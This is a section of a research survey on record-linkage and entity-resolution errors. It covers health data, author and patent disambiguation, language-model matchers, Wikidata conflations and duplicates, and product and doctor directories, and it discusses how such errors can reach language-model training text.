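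Error rates differed by ethnicity. Compared with White children, Black children had about four times the odds of a false match (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 9.4) and 3.6 times the odds of a missed match. For Asian children, the odds ratios were 3.2 and 1.35. Moving a threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so that alone could not have removed both disparities. Better evidence can help. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reports that adding a scoring step to the English rules reduced missed matches and made estimated readmission rates less biased for some groups, including ethnic minorities.

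In another English data set, which links babies to their mothers, false matches were more common than missed ones. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports 71,884 correct links, 636 babies linked to the wrong mother (0.9% of links) and 297 left unlinked (0.4% of babies). Twins and other multiple births made up 2.7% of the correct links but about 20% of the false ones. Newborns with a medical condition made up 8.7% of the correct links and 30% of the missed ones. Both errors were again more common among non-White babies.

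A Scottish project joined 4.9 million census records to the national health register and found a match for 94% of them. The rate was 90% for people of mixed background and 83% for those in the "other ethnic group". Some of the unmatched people may have had no health record. To check for false matches, *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* relinked 630,121 hospital records that already carried a health number, without using that number. At most 503 of them (0.08%) got the wrong number.

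The identifying details of people in these groups are more often missing, changeable or shared. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* lists typing errors, moves, missing values and women's surname changes on marriage as the usual reasons for missed matches. It also gives an example of a false match, in which the software links a survivor to somebody else's death record. Many web pages give a date of death, and a false match of this kind would turn such a page into a report of a living person's death.

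Health services have patient numbers, whereas old censuses offer little more than names, ages and birthplaces. A website that joins people by name, town and approximate age probably works with data more like a census's. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* tested widely used algorithms on US historical data, using two hand-linked data sets and one synthetic one. Trained reviewers judged 15 to 37% of the algorithms' links to be wrong, though the reviewers could also be mistaken. Cautious algorithms can keep the false share of census links below 5%, but they link fewer people.

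### Scientists and inventors

Publication indexes are closer to the web, because anyone can look up an author's profile and other websites reuse the data. *Author Disambiguation in PubMed* (Lerchenmueller and Sorenson, 2016) reports the most favourable result. It tested Author-ity, a system that groups biomedical articles by author, on 36,987 scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which gives each grant holder a unique number. Author-ity had 99.51% precision and 99.64% recall, and did about equally well on common and rare surnames and across ethnic backgrounds. These scientists may have been easy to match, though, because established grant holders tend to have long, detailed publication records.

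OpenAlex, a free index of research in all fields, does much worse on a different test. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared it with the publication records that 30 institutions keep for their own staff. Those records confirmed 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex attributed to the matched researchers, compared with 69.6% for Dimensions, a rival index. An unconfirmed attribution can still be correct if the institution's list is incomplete, so the false share is presumably well below half. Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

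*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a conflated OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, about one a day for 52 years. The paper considers the effect on its own results small, because only 0.01% of the 111,329 authors in its sample had an h-index (a measure of output and citations) above 200. But that threshold catches only implausible profiles. A profile that merges two chemists with 40 papers each looks like one productive chemist. Porter points out that someone eventually notices a missing paper, while another person's work just makes a profile look fuller.

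US patents do not identify inventors by number, so PatentsView, a public database, uses an algorithm to group patents by inventor. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022), Binette, York and colleagues had two staff members independently check the patents of 100 sampled inventors. They estimated the algorithm's precision at 87 to 88% and its recall at 95 to 96%. The staff started from the algorithm's groups and accepted them unless they found a mistake, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

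Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of errors in a follow-up with 400 sampled inventors, reported in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*. They found many wrong merges of people who shared a name, even though other details suggested they were different inventors. Abbreviated middle names, hyphens and reversed name order commonly caused one inventor's records to be split. The F-score differed by about five percentage points for inventors identified as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the estimate is uncertain and relies on software that guessed ethnicity from names.

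### Language models as matchers

Developers can now give two records to a language model and ask whether they describe the same entity. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this on people and organisations. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company records from 293 sources, and its analysts decide which entries refer to the same entity. Smith and colleagues published 755,540 labelled pairs and compared language models with the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions used.

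The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of pairs of different entities that the matcher wrongly linked.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Different entities called the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 3% |

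OpenSanctions deliberately sets a low threshold for its rule-based matcher because it would rather give its analysts extra pairs to review than miss a sanctioned person. The matcher also relies too heavily on names. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name but different fathers and national identity numbers, and the rules gave them a match score of 0.98. The language models did better on such conflicts, and their remaining errors were mostly missed matches, where a name appeared in two scripts or where a date was off by one and the model treated the records as two people.

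An F1 of 99% on this benchmark is less impressive than it sounds, because 76.9% of the pairs are true matches and a program that always answered "same" would score 87%. A third of the pairs also come from automatic merges that contain no negative examples, which raises every matcher's score.

The proportion of matches has a large effect on precision. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on equally difficult pairs of which only 1% were matches, its precision would fall from 98.8% to about 20%, because the 4% of non-matches that it wrongly links would far outnumber the true links. The standard academic benchmarks, most of them about products or publications, have a smaller share of matches than OpenSanctions Pairs, but a far larger one than the one in a million among the athletes' records. Matches make up between 9% and 22% of the pairs in the six benchmarks that *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning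 for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) uses.

Cost also limits where language models can help. Pavani and colleagues paid about $450 per million pairs for a language model's judgements, so comparing every pair among a million records would cost about $225 million. They therefore had the model label a small set of pairs and used those labels to train a matcher that cost $12 per million pairs. Both methods still need blocking first, and a better matcher cannot find a pair that blocking has discarded. The newest models in the OpenSanctions test date from late 2025, and later ones may well make fewer errors on the pairs they are given.

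### From pairs to wrong entries

Knowing the share of published entries that describe two people as one would help predict what a language model might learn from the web. Pairwise precision does not give this share, because large entries contain far more pairs than small ones. Suppose a directory has one correct entry built from 200 records and 100 wrong entries, each merging two people with one record apiece. The correct entry contributes 19,900 true pairs and the wrong ones contribute 100 false pairs, so precision is 99.5% although 99% of the entries are wrong.

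Precision can also be low when few entries are wrong. If 100 correct entries have ten records each and one wrong entry merges two people with 50 records each, precision is only 74%, although about 1% of the entries are wrong.

Other measures come closer to the share of entries that are faulty. B-cubed precision is the average, over all records, of the share of a record's group that belongs to the same entity, so it gives large groups less weight than pairwise precision does. But Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, point out that neither pairwise nor B-cubed scores explicitly separate merged authors from split ones. *Cluster precision* is the share of groups that contain all of one entity's records and nobody else's. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of entries that are conflated or split. The PatentsView follow-up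 estimated cluster precision, but with wide uncertainty, because its sample contained few of the inventors with only one or two patents.

Small benchmarks also overstate precision, as Binette, York and colleagues showed with a toy data set. They ran an algorithm whose precision on the whole data set was 52%, then measured it in the usual way on samples of correctly grouped records. The measured precision was nearly always close to 100%, and never below 80%. A random sample of inventors rarely includes an inventor's namesakes, so the false links to those namesakes are not counted. An estimator that accounts for links leading out of the sample came close to the true 52%.

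A website could have its own entries checked in this way, but its error rate would not apply to a site with different data, rules and thresholds. Even an accurate count of faulty entries would not show how many sentences are false. An entry that merges two swimmers born in Bergen still gives the correct birthplace, but one that merges a swimmer with a coach born elsewhere gives the wrong birthplace for one of them, as does every site that copies it.

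## Conflated and duplicate entries in Wikidata and other knowledge bases

Anyone can edit or copy Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. It has more than 120 million entries, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. About a third of them describe scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, by a contributor writing as Bluerasberry (2026), and more than 10 million describe people. Nobody knows how many of these entries mix up two people, or how many people have two entries, so researchers have counted warning signs and repairs instead.

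### How editors create and match items

Wikidata calls an entry an *item* and gives it a number, such as Q41309 for the composer Franz Liszt. Namesakes have different numbers, so the two Erik Sandvalls can share a name without confusion. An item contains names and short descriptions in many languages, links to Wikipedia articles, and statements such as "date of birth: 1994". Many statements are *external identifiers*, which give the entity's record number in another database.

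Some editors create Wikidata items by hand, while others use bots or tools that upload thousands at once. *Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2023) reports that bots had created 60% of items by July 2023. The community has to approve each bot task in advance. Batch uploads need no approval, but editors can undo a bad batch later. The Wikimedia Phabricator bug report *No label/description conflict detection for new entities* describes one way that duplicates get in. The software checked whether an edit would give two items the same label and description, but it didn't check new items.

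Before uploading a list of authors, an editor must check which of them already have Wikidata items. Such lists often come from *authority files*, which libraries keep to separate books by namesakes and which are meant to have one record per author. Tools such as OpenRefine and Mix'n'match suggest an item for each record, for the editor to accept or reject. A wrong match conflates two people, and a missed match creates a duplicate item. OpenRefine can also match a record to an item because both contain the same identifier from a third database. Nobody then compares the facts, so a mistake in the third database leads to a wrong match in Wikidata.

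Pellizzari di San Girolamo (2026) reports in *Wikidata and authority files* that the Czech national library and Wikimedia Czech Republic ran into this problem when they tried to match authors through VIAF, the Virtual International Authority File, which groups many libraries' records by author. They gave up on VIAF because too many matches were wrong. Comparing names together with dates worked best, for example by requiring the same day of birth or the same years of birth and death. That rule would separate the two Sandvalls, who were born 26 years apart.

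### How a bot copies a conflation

Suppose the swimmer's Wikidata item is correct and links to his entry in a sports database, but the database later merges his entry with the coach's. A bot that adds missing facts from linked entries then copies the coach's birthplace, Malmö, into the swimmer's item. The link was correct when the editor made it, and the bot did only what the community had approved. Pellizzari di San Girolamo describes this kind of error and puts most of the responsibility on the outside database, but doesn't give a figure for how often it happens. The copied fact may look better supported than others in the item because it can cite an outside source.

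Editors who review bot proposals seem to worry much more about duplicates than about conflations. Pellizzari di San Girolamo searched the request pages and found words beginning with "duplicat" on more than a hundred of them, but words beginning with "conflat" on only three. The difference in concern may be smaller than these counts suggest, since a reviewer could raise conflation by asking about wrong matches. Even for duplicates there is no numerical limit, because the community did not approve a maximum duplicate rate for bots when one was proposed in 2018.

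### Warning signs in the identifiers

If both databases are correct, each item should normally have one identifier from the outside database, and no other item should have the same one. Wikidata flags two departures from this rule. A *single-value violation* is one item with two identifiers from the same database. A *unique-value violation* is two items with the same identifier. Either can result from an error in Wikidata or in the other database:

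| Error | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in Wikidata | Two items for the swimmer link to his one library record | Unique-value |
| Duplicate in the library file | The swimmer's one item links to two library records for him | Single-value |
| Conflation in Wikidata | One item for both men links to a library record for each | Single-value |
| Conflation in the library file | An item for each man links to one library record for both | Unique-value |

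The 2026 article by Pellizzari di San Girolamo adds that a conflation on either side can produce either violation. For example, Wikidata might have one item that mixes both men and another, correct item for the coach. If both items link to the coach's library record, the result is a unique-value violation, just as it would be with a simple duplicate in Wikidata. Somebody therefore has to compare the facts to find the cause. A violation can also occur without any error, because certain cataloguing rules give an author's pseudonym a separate record, whereas Wikidata usually has one item for the person and all their pseudonyms.

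A conflation can also go unflagged. If the library has a record for the coach but none for the swimmer, an item that mixes the two men has only one library identifier, which may not appear on any other item. The same can happen when a bot has copied the conflation from a mixed record, because the item then links to that one record.

Searching for people with two birth dates catches some of these cases. It would catch the swimmer's item if the item already listed 1994 when a bot added 1968, but not if it had no birth year before. The search also returns many people whose birth date is disputed, and others whose item lists both a year and a full date in that year.

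Pellizzari di San Girolamo added up both kinds of violation for each of the most common identifiers at the end of August 2023. The last column below shows that total divided by the number of items with the identifier.

| Identifier | Items | Violations | Violations per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIAF (authors, grouped across libraries) | 3,224,729 | 70,566 | 2.19 |
| WorldCat Identities (authors, now superseded) | 1,893,721 | 28,124 | 1.49 |
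| GND (German authority file) | 1,779,731 | 14,360 | 0.81 |
| Freebase (a general knowledge base) | 4,417,648 | 18,953 | 0.43 |
| Google Knowledge Graph | 7,373,446 | 27,236 | 0.37 |
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 32,037,827 | 58,018 | 0.18 |
| ORCID (researchers) | 1,788,906 | 2,708 | 0.15 |

The rate for VIAF is about 14 times the rate for ORCID. A likely reason is that researchers register for an ORCID number themselves, while VIAF matches records from different libraries that seem to belong to the same author. If one library's file attaches a book to the wrong person, that can lead VIAF to merge two authors. But the violations also include Wikidata's own errors, and no automatic method can separate these from the other database's errors.

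The rate of 2.19 violations per 100 items is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of conflated items. Some violations are duplicates, some are errors only in VIAF, and a few are legitimate pseudonyms, while many real conflations may produce no violation. The 2026 article has newer item counts, with VIAF identifiers on 3.65 million items by July 2025, but no newer totals for violations.

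### What editors have removed and merged

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of the database, starting in October 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and never restored. Many of these were not factual errors. For 61.5% of the removed dates, for example, the editor had only changed how the date was written.

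More than a quarter of the removed statements involved an item that had become a *redirect*, the pointer left when an editor merges one item into another. Shenoy and colleagues counted over 2 million redirects and concluded that nobody knows how many duplicates remain. They excluded external identifiers from their analysis of rule violations, so their results cannot be compared with the figures for VIAF and ORCID.

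By September 2023, Wikidata had 4.1 million redirects from merged duplicates and 109.5 million other items, according to Pellizzari di San Girolamo. About 3.6% of all items had therefore been identified as duplicates. Bots had created nearly three quarters of these, but people, working by hand or with batch tools, had created about two thirds of those dating from 2020 or later. These figures exclude duplicates that nobody has noticed, and a rise in merges could mean either that editors are creating more duplicates or that they are getting better at finding them.

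More recent audits have mostly examined how Wikidata classifies things. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, looked for items placed in two categories that Wikidata treats as mutually exclusive, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object". They found about 10 million violations in August 2024 and traced them to 14,480 classes, most of them genes. Wikidata used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for the physical molecule. The item for "food waste" likewise mixed discarded food with the act of wasting it. Both entries conflate two meanings of a term, and one such error near the top of the hierarchy can affect thousands of items below it. Other violations came from faulty rules, including one that did not allow for an aircraft that can land on water.

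Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, randomly sampled Wikidata items from six fields. In most fields, at least 40% of the sampled items had a structural error, typically confusing an example of a class with a subclass. Their strict test counted surplus links as errors, so an item for a swimmer could fail it and still describe only one man. We can therefore infer little about mistaken identity from the result.

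### Why duplicates are easier to find and repair

A duplicate gives an editor two items to compare. If they have similar names and the same date of birth, they are worth checking. A conflated item has no second item to compare it with, so an editor has to notice that its facts don't fit together. This is sometimes easy. In the forum post *Request to unmerge conflated profile LY5R-Z74*, kurby72 (2026) complained about an entry for William Conner on the genealogy site FamilySearch, which said he had married two different women 29 days apart in 1791. But this clue would not have existed if one of the men had never married, or if the site had no record of his marriage.

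Duplicates also make conflations harder to find. A single-value violation can mean a conflated item or a duplicate library record, and the 2026 article reports that duplicate library records are so common that they flood the lists of violations. Wikidata's editors can usually fix only Wikidata, so these duplicates stay on the lists until the libraries correct them. Volunteers on the German Wikipedia send monthly corrections to the libraries behind the GND. The Bavarian State Library, which handles people who died in 1850 or earlier, had a three-year backlog, and the German National Library, which handles everyone else, had a one-year backlog.

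Wikidata's entries on researchers became harder to check in January 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation split the service for searching Wikidata and put scholarly articles in a separate database. A search that compares researchers' biographical details with their publications now has to combine the two databases. Bluerasberry, who develops a tool affected by the split, considers this too difficult in practice. Bluerasberry may not be a neutral judge, but the tool's team now uses a combined copy at the University of Freiburg.

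Repairing a duplicate takes a few seconds. Code the City's *Getting rid of duplicates on Wikidata* gives the example of Marine Scotland, a public body with three items. An editor keeps one and merges the others into it one at a time. The software moves their statements across and leaves redirects, so existing links continue to work. The editor then only has to tidy up names and competing claims. In June 2023, 2,284 people made 27,561 merges. A few duplicates are harder to remove because a Wikipedia edition has two articles about the same thing. Editors had marked 10,538 items with this problem in July 2023.

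An editor repairing a conflation must decide which entity each name, statement, Wikipedia link and link from another item belongs to, and can easily overlook something. Undoing a mistaken merge is also laborious, because the editor has to restore both items separately and check every link that points to them. In the project's first year, a user called jeblad asked for a way to split items (*Split items in Wikidata*, 2012), but the request was declined. Pellizzari di San Girolamo was still proposing a splitting tool in 2023. Wikidata has no statistics on splits because editors make them by hand, whereas its merge tool labels every merge.

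By July 2023, Wikidata's editors had marked 10,341 external identifiers as belonging to records that mix two or more entities. This is the closest thing to a count of conflations, but it includes only those that somebody noticed, and the mixed records are in the outside databases rather than in Wikidata.

Since a wrong merge is so much harder to undo, it makes sense to merge only when the evidence is strong. *AutoOntic* (2026), a system for building knowledge bases automatically, includes an instruction to keep entities separate when in doubt, because "a wrong merge destroys two entities permanently". Wikidata keeps old versions, so the damage there need not be permanent. But a site that has copied only the merged item may lack the information to separate the two men again.

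### Identity links between databases

Many databases name each entity with a web address and publish their entries in a common format, forming a network known as the *semantic web*. A publisher can link two addresses with a relation called *owl:sameAs* to state that they refer to the same thing. This is a much stronger claim than "see also", because everything true of one must then be true of the other. One false link can join two large groups of addresses, as with chained matches in record linkage.

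Suppose 40 addresses correctly refer to the coach and 60 to the swimmer. One false link between the groups implies that each of the 40 refers to the same person as each of the 60, which makes 2,400 false matches. Software that follows the links will apply the coach's birth year to the swimmer under all 60 addresses, even though none of the databases records a wrong birth year.

Raad, Beek and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics*, followed chains of identity links in a collection of more than 500 million. The largest group they found contained over 170,000 identifiers, including those for cities, countries and people such as Albert Einstein. They used the structure of the network to find false links. Identifiers for one entity tend to have many links among themselves, so a lone link between two dense clusters is suspicious. Small groups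 are the hardest to check, and an obscure athlete may have only two or three identifiers.

Some owl:sameAs links connect items within a single database. Wikidata, for example, uses them in its data exports to mark redirects from merged items. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) lists 4,718,524 owl:sameAs links in the company's copy of Wikidata, and these are probably such redirects. The count is consistent with the 4.1 million redirects that existed in September 2023 plus roughly 27,000 merges a month since then.

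### From database entries to training text

The best-documented case of database entries turned into training text is KELM, a corpus of about 18 million sentences that a model wrote from 45 million statements in the English part of Wikidata. According to *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, software divided each item's statements into groups of up to five, choosing facts that often appear together in Wikipedia sentences. The language model T5 then wrote a sentence for each group, and a second model scored how well the sentence matched the statements. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 1% of sentences.

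All the statements in a group come from the same item. This is sensible if the item describes one person, but an item that conflates two people could produce a sentence such as "Erik Sandvall, born in Malmö in 1968, is a Norwegian swimmer". The scoring model would not catch the error, because it checks whether the sentence agrees with the statements, not whether the statements describe the same person. The two conflicting birth years can also end up in different sentences, which hides the contradiction that might have alerted an editor.

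The writing model could also add errors. An early version was given the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, but not his occupation, and called him an Albanian actor. The researchers reduced such errors with further training on cleaner examples. Human raters then gave a sample of the sentences an average of 4.36 out of 5 for how accurately they conveyed the statements, but were not asked whether the statements were true.

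The researchers tested the corpus by adding it to the documents that a model called REALM could search. REALM's accuracy rose from 49% to 77% on questions about birth dates and from 80% to 84% on questions about birthplaces. It evidently used the facts well when it could look them up, and there is little reason to think it would have treated facts from a mixed item differently. The experiment did not test this, or what a model would retain from the sentences without looking them up.

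Converting a database to text can also create ambiguity. Langlais and colleagues replaced the item numbers in Wikidata with names when they added it to Common Corpus. If the two Sandvalls had separate, correct items, the text would contain two sets of true statements under one name. Names in KELM sometimes distinguish namesakes, as with "Edu (footballer, born 1949)", but only where the source includes such a label.

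Later repairs to Wikidata do not change text already generated from it. If an editor in 2023 separated two people who had shared an item, a 2020 copy of KELM would still contain the sentences that mix them up. Comparing old and new versions of an item could therefore reveal which false sentences a model might have seen. With Common Corpus, a researcher would first need to confirm that the model's training text included the Wikidata part. Langlais and colleagues describe that part as the latest addition to the corpus and do not state whether their two models were trained on it.

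## Errors of identity in business listings and product catalogues

Wikidata's edit history is public, so anyone can count the merges and repairs. Shops, map services and insurers seldom publish the history of their entries, so researchers look for errors by telephoning businesses, comparing directories, or testing matching software on products whose identity they already know. Many of the resulting error rates are high, but most count outdated facts as well as errors of identity.

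### How a listing comes about

A shopping site builds much of its catalogue from merchants' offers. Each merchant sends a *feed*, a regularly updated file of what it sells, and the site's software may also read the merchant's web pages. *Synthesizing Products for Online Catalogs* (2011) describes a system that automatically turns these offers into catalogue entries and was tested on more than 800,000 offers from Bing Shopping. The software has to match different names for the same attribute, such as when one merchant lists a drive's "Hard Disk Size" and another its "Capacity".

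Business listings come from more varied sources. Owners can create listings on Google Maps, data suppliers sell files of names and addresses, and some directories scrape other sites. US health insurers collect doctors' details from medical practices. The plans interviewed for *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy* often did this by hand with few staff, and some used outside vendors.

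Products can be identified by their *GTIN*, or global trade item number, the number under the barcode. For example, the GTIN of the Pyramid PA305 amplifier is 00068888883955 (*Harvesting Entities from the Web Using Unique Identifiers*, 2015). Many shops include product numbers in their pages' code using schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling facts on web pages. Software can then match two shops' pages for the same product even if the titles share no words, as long as both shops entered the right number.

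### A pump in two sizes and a clinic that moved

Suppose Halden Pump Works, the invented pump maker, sells its G4 garden pump in two sizes, each with its own GTIN. The small pump weighs 6 kg and moves 40 litres a minute, and the large one weighs 11 kg and moves 90. A shop copies the small pump's page to make the large pump's, and forgets to change the GTIN. A shopping site then merges the two pages into one listing for a G4 that doesn't exist, weighing 6 kg and moving 90 litres a minute.

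The large pump can also end up as several products. Three shops that leave out the GTIN might call it "Halden G4 Garden Pump, Large", "HPW G4-L 90 l/min" and "Gartenpumpe Halden G4 groß". If the software misses the matches, the site has three entries for one pump, each with some of the reviews. If one entry gives the weight as 17 kg, nothing else in it contradicts that figure.

Merging two variants is sometimes correct. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, point out that retailers assign stock codes at different levels of detail, so one shop's code for a basic product can correctly match several codes elsewhere for different colours or bundles. Merging two colours of the G4 could do little harm, but merging two sizes under a single weight would make the weight wrong for at least one of them.

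Suppose a clinic called Brightwater Dental moves from Mill Street to Station Road. The owner creates a listing for the new address on a map service, while a data supplier keeps sending the service the old one. Because the addresses and phone numbers differ, the service's software doesn't match the two listings, and both stay live. The Mill Street listing is outdated, and the service has also split one clinic into two. If it had kept a single listing with the old address, the only error would have been an outdated fact.

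If two unrelated clinics in neighbouring towns are both called Brightwater Dental, software that relies on the name may merge them. Patients' complaints about one clinic then lower the other's rating, and updating either address would not fix this.

### How well software matches products

Listings for two separate products can differ by a single character. "Jon" and "John" may well be the same person, but a 128GB phone and a 256GB phone are different products. The retail data that Karapiperis and colleagues published include two Nivea sun sprays that differ only in protection factor and two Lipton iced teas that differ only in flavour.

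This makes it hard to choose which pairs to compare. A search for shared words can miss a match between "PS5" and "PlayStation 5". A search by meaning finds it, but tends to bring up the PlayStation 4 as well. Karapiperis and colleagues tried both kinds of search, alone and combined, and then had a language model judge the candidate pairs. None of the models was trained for the task.

On Abt-Buy, a standard test set from two retailers, the best combination used a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, and reached 83% precision and 91% recall, so about one link in six was wrong. GPT-5 did worse with the same candidates, mainly because it missed more than half of the true matches. On a harder set from Amazon and Google, the best F1 was 0.53 with recall of about 0.79, which implies that only about 40% of the links were right. On a set from Amazon and Walmart, the best F1 was about 0.49. The language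 models that matched sanctions records reached 99%, but they only had to judge ready-made pairs, most of which were true matches. Newer models may well do better on products too.

Karapiperis and colleagues also had language models rewrite product descriptions in a standard form before matching, which made the matching itself much faster. They warn that if the model invents a specification while rewriting, the error stays in the index. A site that published the rewritten descriptions would put any such confabulation on the web.

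The largest public collection of matched products comes from Web Data Commons, a University of Mannheim project. According to *ProMap* (2023), it has 26 million offers from 79,000 websites, grouped automatically by the identifiers in the shops' schema.org labels. If a shop put a small pump's GTIN on a large pump's page, it would create a false match in the data that researchers use to train and test matching software.

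The WDC Products benchmark draws its offers from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplies much training text for language models. The version used in *SC-Block* (2023) is 80% "corner cases", meaning different products that look alike or the same product described in very different words. An error rate on such pairs would overstate the rate in an ordinary catalogue. When Karapiperis and colleagues matched 100,000 of these offers against 2 million others, they left out language models because of the cost.

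### What audits of doctors' directories count

The most detailed audits of business listings concern US doctors, because insurers must publish which doctors their plans cover and anyone can phone to check. In 2014, Jack Resneck and three colleagues checked listings this way for dermatologists in Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public insurance for older Americans. Of 4,754 listings in 12 metropolitan areas, 2,164 (45.5%) were duplicates within the same plan. *Medicare Advantage plans are lying about their networks*, a commentary from PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public insurance, reprints these results.

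They then called the doctors in the remaining 2,590 listings. In 8.5% of cases the doctor had died, retired or moved away, and in another 17.9% the callers could not make contact, sometimes because the number was wrong. Only 26.6% of the original listings were unique and led to an appointment. That much-quoted figure reflects duplicates, outdated entries and doctors who were full. The 45.5% is closer to a rate of splits, although it may include doctors who had a separate entry for each office.

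Other audits remove the duplicates first and count only what is left. Tran, Mettias and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Dermatologist Listings in Hawai‘i’s Medicaid (Med-QUEST) Physician Directories*, checked 473 unique listings in Hawaii's directories for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They found at least one error in 411 of them (86.9%), and 425 errors in all. Grouping their categories gives this breakdown:

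| Type of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about whether the doctor accepts the insurance or new patients | 136 | 32% |
| Doctor no longer practises, or practises outside Hawaii | 113 | 27% |
| Wrong location, address, phone number, specialty or language | 120 | 28% |
| No phone number | 56 | 13% |

Most identity errors would fall in the third group, so they probably account for well under a third of the total. Even in that group, a wrong location may mean that the doctor has moved or never worked at the listed address. The callers found both, as well as phone numbers of unrelated people and addresses of unrelated businesses.

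Federal reviews found the same problem in Medicare Advantage directories, which CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checked in three rounds. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 reported mistakes at 45.1% of 11,646 locations in the first round. LaPointe, writing for the trade site RevCycleIntelligence, gave figures of 52% for the second and almost 49% for the third. *Breadth and Exclusivity of Hospital and Physician Networks in US Insurance Markets* reports that 74% of the errors in CMS audits concerned a clinic's location or contact details, and that many of the others involved doctors who had retired or moved.

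In the first round, some of the wrong phone numbers belonged to other businesses or private homes. A stranger's number could end up in a doctor's entry through a false match, a typing error, or a phone company reassigning an old number. The published totals don't distinguish these causes.

*Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), mostly measured outdated facts. It compared directories with treatment records to find listed mental-health providers who had not seen a single member of the plan in 2023. On average, 55% of the listed providers in the Medicare Advantage plans and 28% in the Medicaid plans were inactive in this sense. A follow-up survey, with 247 responses, suggested that 72% of the inactive providers should not have been in the directory. One had retired years earlier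 but still had 19 listed locations.

The survey also found a possible identity error involving an insurer. One provider believed that a Medicare plan listed her because she had a contract with a commercial plan from the same parent company. If she was right, somebody had treated the two plans as one.

Many wrong addresses come from confusing a practice with its doctors. The first CMS review found that group practices tended to report data for the whole group, so a directory may list every doctor at every office. Such an entry may never have been true, though it can look outdated. It is a kind of conflation, because it records facts about the practice as facts about each doctor.

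CMS is now building a national directory, and early counts suggest that it contains many repeated records. AINPI (2026), an open-source audit, found 3.41 million organisation records in the May release but only 1.999 million distinct provider numbers, or about 1.7 records per number. It found no repeats among individual practitioners. AINPI also reported that surplus organisation records had risen fourfold since April, but its notes on the April release suggest that the earlier figure counted something else. Some of the repeats may be legitimate entries for branches, so they would need to be checked before being treated as errors.

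Better data on accuracy may follow. *A more accurate Medicare Advantage provider directory on the way* (American Medical Association) describes a 2026 law that requires annual audits of these directories, with public scores from 2029. CMS proposed rules in October to carry out the directory provisions, and most of the changes would take effect in 2028, according to *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). But a single score for each plan would again count duplicates and outdated entries together.

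### Fake listings on maps

Research on map services has concentrated on fraud. Grundman and Thomas (2017), in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, reported that fewer than 0.5% of local searches led to fake listings. The figure comes from a study by Google and the University of California San Diego, which analysed more than 100,000 fraudulent listings. Search Engine Land's *Is Google really keeping fake listings off Google Maps?* pointed out that the study counted a listing as abusive only if Google had suspended it at some point. The study therefore treated any active fakes that Google had not caught as legitimate.

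Even a complete count of fake listings would leave out mistakes about the identity of real businesses. A locksmith that a fraudster registers at an empty address doesn't exist, whereas Brightwater Dental's two listings describe the same real practice. There seems to be no comparable public figure for ordinary duplicates on maps, or for firms that share a name and receive each other's reviews.

### Why copies look like confirmations

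Suppose five directories give Mill Street as the clinic's address. Assume Mill Street and Station Road are equally likely beforehand, and each directory is right 70% of the time. If all five checked independently, the odds in favour of Mill Street are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four copied the fifth, the odds are 7 to 3, because there was only one check. A reader of the five pages usually cannot tell which case applies, and a language model trained on them gives each copy as much weight as an independent check.

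Directories that share a source can repeat an error without copying one another. The average US practice contracts with about 20 health plans, according to Tran and colleagues. If its office manager wrongly tells each plan that every doctor works at every office, about 20 directories will contain the same mistake.

Directories that combine other directories can also collect their errors. Hawaii's state directory covers the doctors from all the plans, and 96.8% of its 315 listings had an error, compared with 54.5% to 76.1% in the four plans' separate directories. The state directory may have taken in mistakes from several sources and corrected few of them, but the study didn't trace where the entries came from.

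Something similar may have happened on Medicare Plan Finder, the government's site for comparing plans. In 2025 the site began to show directory data compiled by a private vendor, according to a letter of complaint from House Ways and Means Democrats (2025). *The Washington Post* soon found duplicate addresses and contradictory statements about which plans covered a doctor, according to Becker's *Directory errors reported in Medicare plan finder*. CMS warned in *NEW Special Election Period for Incorrect Provider Information in Medicare Plan Finder* that some of the information might be wrong. Readers might still take an address on an official site as independent confirmation of the insurer's entry.

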